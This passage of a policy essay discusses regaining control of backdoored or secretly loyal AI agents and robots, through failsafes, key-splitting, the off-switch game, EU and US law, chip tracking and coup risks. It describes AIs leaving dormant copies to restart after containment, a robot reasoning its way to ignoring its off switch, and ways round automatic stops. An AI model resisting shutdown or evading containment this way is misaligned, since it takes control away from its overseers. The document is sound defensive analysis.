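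Isolation fails if there is a connection the owner doesn't know about, like the tunnel in the Go1. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the hospital can cut only its own side. Isolation also doesn't stop payloads that need no connection. An agent triggered by a date to delete files will still delete any files it can reach offline. Isolation can also cause harm, since a care robot without a network can't call an ambulance.

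The credentials to revoke are those that let people into the agent and those that let the agent into other systems. The hospital should cancel the engineer's login and the agent's access to the purchasing account. It should do so from a computer the agent can't reach, or the agent may be able to read the new passwords.

Revoking credentials doesn't disable a trigger phrase that a model learned in training, because the trigger is in the weights and doesn't depend on a credential. The owner may lack the authority to revoke a key, as Go1 owners did until Unitree acted. An intruder with administrator rights can revoke the owner's credentials first. An owner who has lost a key may need that same key to cancel it.

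### Stopping every copy

A stop command is only as reliable as the software that carries it out. A compromised program can report that it has shut down while it keeps running. Cutting the power avoids this problem, but a robot that loses power while lifting someone may drop them.

Some robots stop automatically when part of their software fails. *My robot stopped. Which service died?* (Staple, 2026) describes a home-built robot that runs each behaviour as a separate service. If certain services fail, the messaging system that connects them sends a stop signal on their behalf. This suits a machine with motors, but it also reacts to harmless faults. Staple traced one failure to the voice service, which needs a headset that isn't always plugged in. The mechanism would not detect a service that an intruder had taken over and kept running.

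Other copies of the agent may survive. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that an AI system deliberately working against human control might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once people relax their precautions. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends eliminating the threat before lifting any containment. The framework is about global catastrophes, but its reasoning also applies to a company that restarts its network while a forgotten test server still runs the old agent.

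A publisher that has released a model for download can delete its own copy and warn users, but it can't recall the copies on their machines. Some users will never see the warning, and the key holder has no reason to delete their copy.

### Restoring a trusted version and checking it

A backup of backdoored weights contains the backdoor. NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, but current tests may not detect a backdoor in a model. The owner therefore needs to know when the tampering happened to choose a backup made before it. If poisoned examples were spread throughout the pretraining data, no clean copy exists.

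Signing models solves part of this problem. In November 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI published a guide to signing models and the records of how they were made, alongside its incident framework. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), the aim is to prevent tampering before deployment. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but a developer can unknowingly sign a model that already contains a backdoor.

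Restoring the weights also leaves the agent's stored memory, software packages and documents unchanged, and any of these may reinstall the channel. NIST adds that the owner may have to replace the hardware too if the attacker is highly sophisticated and the owner hasn't discovered all of the attacker's methods.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the restored system by trying to reproduce the attack, then returning the system to service in stages with closer monitoring than before. Repeating the input that caused a fault is usually a good test of ordinary software, but Microsoft points out that an AI model may respond differently to the same prompt tomorrow, so one clean result proves little. If the owner knows the trigger and the backdoor still works on 10% of attempts, the chance that 20 tests all look clean is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It takes 29 tests to bring that chance below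 5%. If the owner doesn't know the trigger, even thousands of clean tests may be no evidence that the backdoor is gone.

### The off-switch game

Regaining control is harder if the agent has a reason to resist. A machine that is switched off can achieve hardly any goals, or as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a machine with no fear of death may therefore have a reason to protect itself.

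Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to design a goal that would make an agent accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead considers a robot that is unsure what its owner wants.

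The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The human knows whether *U* is positive or negative, but the robot has only a rough idea. It has three choices:

1. Act at once and bypass the human, which is worth *U*.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. Propose the action and wait. The human either switches the robot off, which is worth 0, or lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*.

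A rational human allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones. The expected value of waiting is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than the value of acting at once or of switching off. Waiting is strictly better if, given the robot's beliefs, *U* could be either positive or negative. The human's decision provides useful information, and a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the human has no reason to avoid that decision.

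This result depends on the strong assumptions that the robot cares only about the human's interests but is unsure what they are, and that the human is good at judging the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If the robot is certain of *U*, any chance that the human will choose wrongly makes waiting for the human's decision a bad idea.

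They also worked out how uncertainty and human error trade off. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and *π*′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad. The second term is the loss from being overruled if the human's choices were unrelated to *U*. A designer can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want is useless.

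A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), calls the normal distribution and the original model of human error typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their game, which is that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

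A backdoor violates the first assumption because, when the trigger appears, the agent carries out the payload regardless of what the owner prefers. A secretly loyal agent may weigh its options carefully, but it does so for someone other than its owner. The agent learns nothing about what benefits the supplier from the hospital's wish to stop a purchase, so its only reason to wait for the hospital's approval is to avoid suspicion.

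### When an intruder may hold the switch

The game also assumes that the right person is pressing the switch. The author's own example below, which uses invented numbers, drops that assumption.

A robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for an overseer who allows the action only if it is good has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

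Now suppose that with probability *q* an intruder holds the switch, blocks the action when it is good and allows it when it is bad. Waiting for the intruder is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Overall, waiting is worth

(1 − *q*) × 6 + *q* × (−8) = 6 − 14*q*.

The value of waiting falls below zero once *q* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, and the robot should then switch itself off instead of asking for permission. A broken switch does much less damage than a stolen one. If the switch allowed half of all actions at random, waiting would be worth 6 − 7*q*, and the robot should wait unless *q* exceeded 6/7.

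Switching off is a tolerable response to a suspected intruder, but a robot may respond worse when its planned action is more promising. Suppose the action has a 0.8 chance of yielding +10 and a 0.2 chance of yielding −20. Acting at once is worth 4, and waiting is worth 8 − 12*q*, where *q* is the probability the robot assigns to an intruder controlling the switch. Once *q* exceeds one third, the robot does best by ignoring the switch. It can't tell who is pressing it, so it ignores its real owner as well. An attacker could cause this without stealing the switch, by convincing the robot that somebody probably had.

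If the key is lost, nobody can answer the robot in the original example. If the robot treats silence as permission, waiting is worth −2, the same as acting at once. If it treats silence as an order to stop, waiting is worth 0. A designer can therefore limit the harm from a lost key by making the robot stop when it gets no answer, provided that stopping is safe.

### The case for a secret failsafe

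A failsafe is itself a control channel. It must be able to override the system when every other control has failed, which makes it valuable to a thief. Hackers have stolen records connected with access that was built for the American police. An owner without a failsafe may be unable to regain control of a system, but adding one gives others another way to take control.

One option is to keep the failsafe secret. People are unlikely to steal or disable a failsafe they don't know exists, and an agent that resists shutdown can't plan around it either. Secrecy helps most against insiders and agents that can read the company's files, since both would find an ordinary failsafe in the documentation. Kamski's exit supports this approach, because it still worked years after he had left CyberLife.

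But a secret failsafe is a hidden control channel installed with good intentions, and it has the same faults as any other. The owner can't use it unless the installer reveals it, as Kamski did, and the installer may be dead, unreachable or hostile. Staff can't hold regular drills without exposing it, so nobody knows whether it still works. An auditor who finds it can't tell from the code whether it was meant for rescue or attack, and would be right to remove it. The woman with the care robot would again depend on the goodwill of someone she has never heard of.

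Secrecy also removes any deterrent effect. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment measures make an AI system less confident that a takeover would succeed, but a measure can't do that if the system doesn't know about it. A defender of secrecy could answer that the system might suspect hidden measures anyway and be deterred by the uncertainty. An owner can get much of the deterrent benefit by announcing that the system has several independent stops, without publishing all the details of how they are wired.

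The argument for secrecy is stronger for a failsafe's keys than for its existence. Modern encryption also combines a public method with a secret key. Owners can know that an override exists, what it does and who may use it, and an intruder who knows the same things still can't operate it without the key.

### What a disclosed failsafe needs

The failsafe has to be independent of the agent's software. On a robot, a separate switch could cut power to the motors without involving the main computer, with mechanical brakes to hold up anyone the robot is lifting. For the hospital's agent, a separate gateway could hold the purchasing credentials and pass on each approved order. Closing the gateway would stop the purchases even if the model kept submitting orders. Gruetzemacher similarly favours controls that rest on physical and mathematical limits, such as authorisation enforced by hardware, because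 even a very capable system can't get around them by persuasion.

The designer must also decide whether a person or a machine triggers the failsafe. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls, because events may move too fast for people. For an AI system that resists, Gruetzemacher prefers measures that people authorise and escalate in stages, since an intelligent opponent adapts to them. An automatic stop can handle a runaway purchasing agent, but an intruder who learns what triggers it can stay just below the limit, or trigger it repeatedly until staff disable it.

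Authentication keeps strangers from using the failsafe, but it shouldn't be equally strict for every command. Anyone in the room should be able to stop the care robot with a button, because a visitor who sees it hurting the woman won't know a password. Restarting it or changing its instructions should require proof of identity. A remote command should also carry a digital signature and a single-use number, so that an eavesdropper can't record a genuine command and send it again later.

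Deciding who holds the keys means balancing the risk of theft against the risk of loss. A single key is easy to lose or steal. Cryptographers can split control among several people so that a chosen number of them must act together. The next table assumes, for illustration, that each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gains control | Chance that the owners lose control through lost keys |
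|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Three keys, any one is enough | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Three keys, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three keys, all needed | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring any two of three keys reduces both risks. The woman, her daughter and her doctor could each hold one. The calculation fails if the keys aren't independent, for example because all three are on phones that back up to the same account. The arrangement also gives no protection against a manufacturer that can reach two keys by itself. Stopping the robot in an emergency should still take only one person.

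The owners need a way to revoke a key and issue a new one without the maker's help, or they will lose the failsafe if the company closes. Revoking a key should require at least two key holders, because an intruder with one stolen key could try to cancel the others. A physical reset inside the robot can serve as a last resort, as long as it erases the old credentials and leaves the robot inactive until somebody loads software they trust.

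Every use of the failsafe should leave a record that the agent and the key holders can't alter. NIST recommends constantly copying logs to a small number of separate servers and limiting who has access to them. The woman, or someone she trusts, should receive a notice whenever anybody uses the override. This won't prevent a key holder from abusing it, but it means that the abuse is no longer secret and she can revoke the key. (Whether anyone has a legal duty to provide such a stop is a separate question.)

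Finally, owners have to test the failsafe regularly. Batteries run down, key holders change jobs, and an update may connect a supposedly independent switch to the main computer. NIST gives high priority to testing backups, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends practicing system restoration regularly. A useful drill would stop the agent in the middle of real work, with one key holder absent and the manufacturer's servers disconnected, and then restore it from the backup. If Moxie's owners had tried this on the day they bought the robot, they would have found that they couldn't restore it while they still had time to return it.

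## What laws and company policies require

A manufacturer could add all of these safeguards voluntarily, but the law determines whether it must. For hidden channels, the most important questions are whether the maker must disclose remote access, whether a person must be able to stop the system, whether anyone independent must look for hidden channels, and who is liable if somebody uses one. None of the main European and American rules covers all four questions, and some of the most relevant rules don't apply yet.

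### What is in force in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but neither is binding yet. An amendment that postponed many of the high-risk duties took effect six days before that date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to another law firm, VdA.

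| Text | What it is | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Law | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law on connected products | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, security requirements from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Law on compensation | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
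| US connected-vehicle rule | Regulation | In force; the software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030 |
| US Chip Security Act | Bill | Part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by 9 December |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Voluntary declaration | Signed on 9 November |
| UK "Manchester Compact" | Proposal | No agreed text |
| Microsoft's code of conduct for its models | Company policy | Draft, not yet used in training |

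### Disclosing remote access

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering the robot dog with an undocumented tunnel. From December 2027, anyone who sells a connected product in the EU must protect it from unauthorised access, limit its external interfaces and ship it with secure default settings. A robot with the password "123" would almost certainly fail these requirements. But the Act does not plainly require a maker to tell buyers about every way it can reach their product. The information that comes with a product must mention foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks. These arguably include a secret tunnel, though a maker that considers its own access safe might not mention it.

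The reporting duties already apply. A manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product. Under the Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. A manufacturer that abused its own channel would have to report that too. Researchers who take over their own robot to demonstrate a flaw don't meet the definition, so the Go1's tunnel, which has no known misuse, might never have required a report.

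Road vehicles fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they have separate rules. A United Nations regulation on software updates, which the EU applies to new vehicles, requires the maker to tell the user before an update runs. The user may still not learn what else the same connection could do. Ruter took a bus into a mountain to investigate this.

In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued a connected-vehicle rule that bans the import and sale of communications software, automated-driving software and certain communications equipment from suppliers with close enough links to China or Russia. The rule also stops carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. The software ban starts with model year 2027, so it already affects cars now on sale.

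This approach doesn't depend on finding a channel, which is useful because detection is so unreliable. It is also crude, because a Chinese supplier loses its customers even if it has no hidden access, while an American carmaker with an undisclosed login is unaffected. The 2025 rule covers only passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it wouldn't keep a Chinese city bus off American roads.

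### Stopping the system

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the clearest legal requirement that people be able to stop an AI system. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to notice anomalies.

The article leaves two gaps. First, it doesn't require the stop button to be independent of the system's own software, so a stop command that a compromised program can ignore might technically comply. Article 15 requires resilience against attack, though, and a strict regulator could read the two articles together as requiring independence. Second, the article covers only high-risk systems, which probably excludes a hospital's purchasing agent, however much money it controls, because Annex III doesn't list buying supplies as a high-risk use.

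The Cyber Resilience Act requires that owners be able to reset a product to its original state. A reset helps against an intruder who gained access after the product left the factory, but it doesn't remove a backdoor installed there, because the backdoor is part of the original state.

### Looking for hidden channels

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and ready-made models, both of which can create a hidden channel. But the general duty at the start of that paragraph is to resist "unauthorised third parties". That phrase clearly covers an outsider who plants documents on the web, but it may not cover an engineer at the company and certainly doesn't cover the company itself.

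For most uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies, though some biometric systems are an exception. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of ordinary products also assess their own products. That act classes talking, internet-connected toys as "important", so the maker of a robot like Moxie would need an outside assessment unless it followed the official standards. Makers of connected vehicles send the US government yearly declarations about their own supply chains.

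Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not anyone uses the models for a high-risk purpose. They are the part of the Act most likely to cover a secret loyalty today, but the Act doesn't mention secret loyalties, and it lets developers do the testing themselves.

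### Liability

Most countries make it a crime to enter somebody else's computer without authorisation, so the person who uses a hidden channel is usually the easiest to condemn, though also the hardest to catch. A manufacturer that uses its own login may have a defence if the customer accepted terms of service that allowed it, even if the clause was deep in a long document.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The directive counts software as a product and weak cybersecurity as a possible defect. Suppose a stranger steals an engineer's login and uses it to make a care robot drop an elderly woman. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the stranger. She must normally prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but a court can order the manufacturer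 to hand over evidence. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, which could matter a great deal if no expert can find the backdoor.

The hospital is in a weaker position. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury and for damage to property and data that they don't use only for work. It doesn't cover money an organisation loses by overpaying a favoured supplier, so the hospital would have to sue for fraud or breach of contract. Regulators will also be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for large firms) for breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the fines don't go to the victims.

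### The dispute over AI chips

All of these laws treat remote control of a product as a danger to its owner, but some American lawmakers want remote control of AI chips because they distrust the owner. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the limits by buying through other countries.

In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips as a physicist, wanted rules that would track exported chips and prevent them from booting without a proper licence. Tracking reveals where a chip is, while a boot licence lets the key holder switch it off.

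The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, is about tracking. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a version for the House in June. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require exported AI chips to have some mechanism that reliably shows whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. Inspections of the buyer's data centre would count, as would regular statements from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for. The most technical option is a location check by "ping":

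1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a decoy machine in Singapore.

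Supporters argue that export limits mean little if nobody can tell where the chips are. The sponsors of the original House version of the U.S. *Chip Security Act* (2025) added that better detection could allow looser limits and larger shipments to friendly countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips and that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use.

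The industry objects to the requirements partly on feasibility grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, quotes Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. However, the Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", so the feasibility objection looks weak.

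Nvidia's security objection deserves more weight. In his August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a switch built into a chip would help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s with a backdoor for the government. Outside researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber contrasted built-in switches with tools that the owner chooses to turn on, such as remote wiping of a lost phone. Foreign buyers have a similar worry. Shortly before Reber's post, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

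Reber's argument is strong against boot licences, even though Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling chips that nobody tracks or disables. A thief who stole the licensing key could shut down data centres in many countries at once, or approve smuggled chips, and a failure of the licensing server could accidentally do as much damage. The argument is weaker against a location check. Someone who broke into that system would learn where chips are and could perhaps fake some answers, but couldn't turn the chips off. The remaining danger is that a bug in the added software could give an intruder more control.

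Huizenga's text reflects this distinction by stating that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. Read literally, this means the law doesn't require a kill switch, which is weaker than forbidding one. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the bill as going further by prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's version also requires later studies of stronger mechanisms to examine whether those mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

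The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need about ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. The estimate leaves out most of what chipmakers would spend, because budget rules don't count conditions on an export licence as a cost imposed on companies.

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Act and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The negotiators may have changed details of the June text. If the President signs the bill this month, the June timetable would give the Secretary until December 2027 to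 issue the final rule. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect, which would revive the argument about switches.

### Promises and proposals

The Paris Call contains the most direct promise of a fail-safe that AI companies have made together. In the text on the Dutch government's page, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. This commitment doesn't cover models that people have already downloaded. Developers also promise to disclose known risks, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely to expose a secret loyalty.

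The declaration's other commitments are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and policymakers "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. The declaration doesn't mention backdoors, hidden loyalties or undisclosed remote access, or specify who may operate the shutdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks force, and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign. Published lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch page lists nine of each, including Britain and Japan.

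On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

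The first three match three of the questions about hidden channels better than anything in the Paris Call, but liability is missing. There is also no definition of a legitimate controller, and a system that obeys a hidden key holder is still under human control. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, but it will have to write them without dependable tests. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

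Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 applies to the company's own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027. A code like this could make a model easier to stop in ordinary use, but it offers little protection against a backdoor because it doesn't restrain the people who train the model.

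### When the certifier is the installer

Most of these laws and policies rely on the developer to vouch for its own system. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how dangerous that could be. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials could refuse. As AI systems take over more of that work, a small group might need hardly anyone else. If the head of an AI company secretly made its models loyal to himself, and the army and civil service then adopted them, AI systems throughout the state could serve him without anyone else knowing.

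An ordinary safety check might not stop someone who controls it. That person can decide which version the testers receive, how long they have, who is on the team and whether anyone reads the report. If AI systems do most of the testing, a model loyal to that person may be inspecting its own replacement. The resulting certificate would be worse than useless, since it would persuade the army to buy the system.

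Moving certification to a government agency gives government officials an opportunity to approve a model with a hidden channel. Davidson and colleagues also worry about heads of state, who might want loyal AI systems as much as any executive. Dual EC is a partial precedent, since one American agency published it as a standard after another had supplied the weakness. The remedies therefore try to prevent any one person or institution from both changing a model and approving it.

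### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to require two people to approve any change to a training run. Suppose 20 employees can make such changes, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to install a backdoor. If employees can act alone, one willing person is enough, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If two must act together, the chance that there are at least two is about 1.7%. Reviewing 200 changes a week for half an hour each would take 100 hours, or about two and a half full-time engineers, which is a small expense for a leading AI company.

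A second approval is little protection against an executive who hires, pays and dismisses the reviewers, because he can pressure an honest one or appoint a friend. The second approval therefore has to come from someone he can't dismiss, such as a representative of an outside body. This costs money, and the outsider can delay a product or leak its secrets. Reviewers also have to understand what they approve, because a poisoned dataset may look harmless to both of them.

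Records help when a reviewer misses something. A developer can log every dataset, code change and random seed, and regularly give an outside body a hash of the log, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character. The outside body doesn't need to see the data. Storing the data costs little, since ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Companies may be more worried that a complete record would help people who sue them over copyright or privacy. The hash can prove that nobody has changed the log since the outside body received it, but not that the entries were true when insiders made them.

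An outside audit is the most burdensome measure. Questioning a model isn't enough to expose a narrow loyalty, so auditors need the weights and preferably the training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Anyone given access could steal the weights, and an auditor with permission to change them could install a backdoor, so auditors should have read-only access on machines the company secures. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Funding audits through a public levy on developers would weaken that incentive, but it would give more influence to the government, which may itself want to control the model.

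Audits also go out of date, because a certificate applies to one set of weights and developers update their models often. An independent party could detect a swapped model by comparing the fingerprint of the audited file with that of the file on the company's servers, but this check would also flag every legitimate update. A regulator would then have to choose between requiring a new audit each time, which could delay urgent security fixes, and exempting small changes. Someone installing a backdoor would try to make it qualify for the exemption, and experiments have shown that a very small edit can be enough to create one.

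A hospital that buys an agent today can write some of the missing duties into its contract. These include a full list of remote access, a way to stop the agent without the supplier's help, copies of the change log, and compensation if anyone uses a channel that the supplier didn't disclose. Large buyers can insist on such terms, though a small clinic probably can't. A contract also gives the supplier a reason to watch its own staff. But the engineer who trained the agent to favour one company didn't sign the contract, and the supplier may ask him to draw up the list of remote access.
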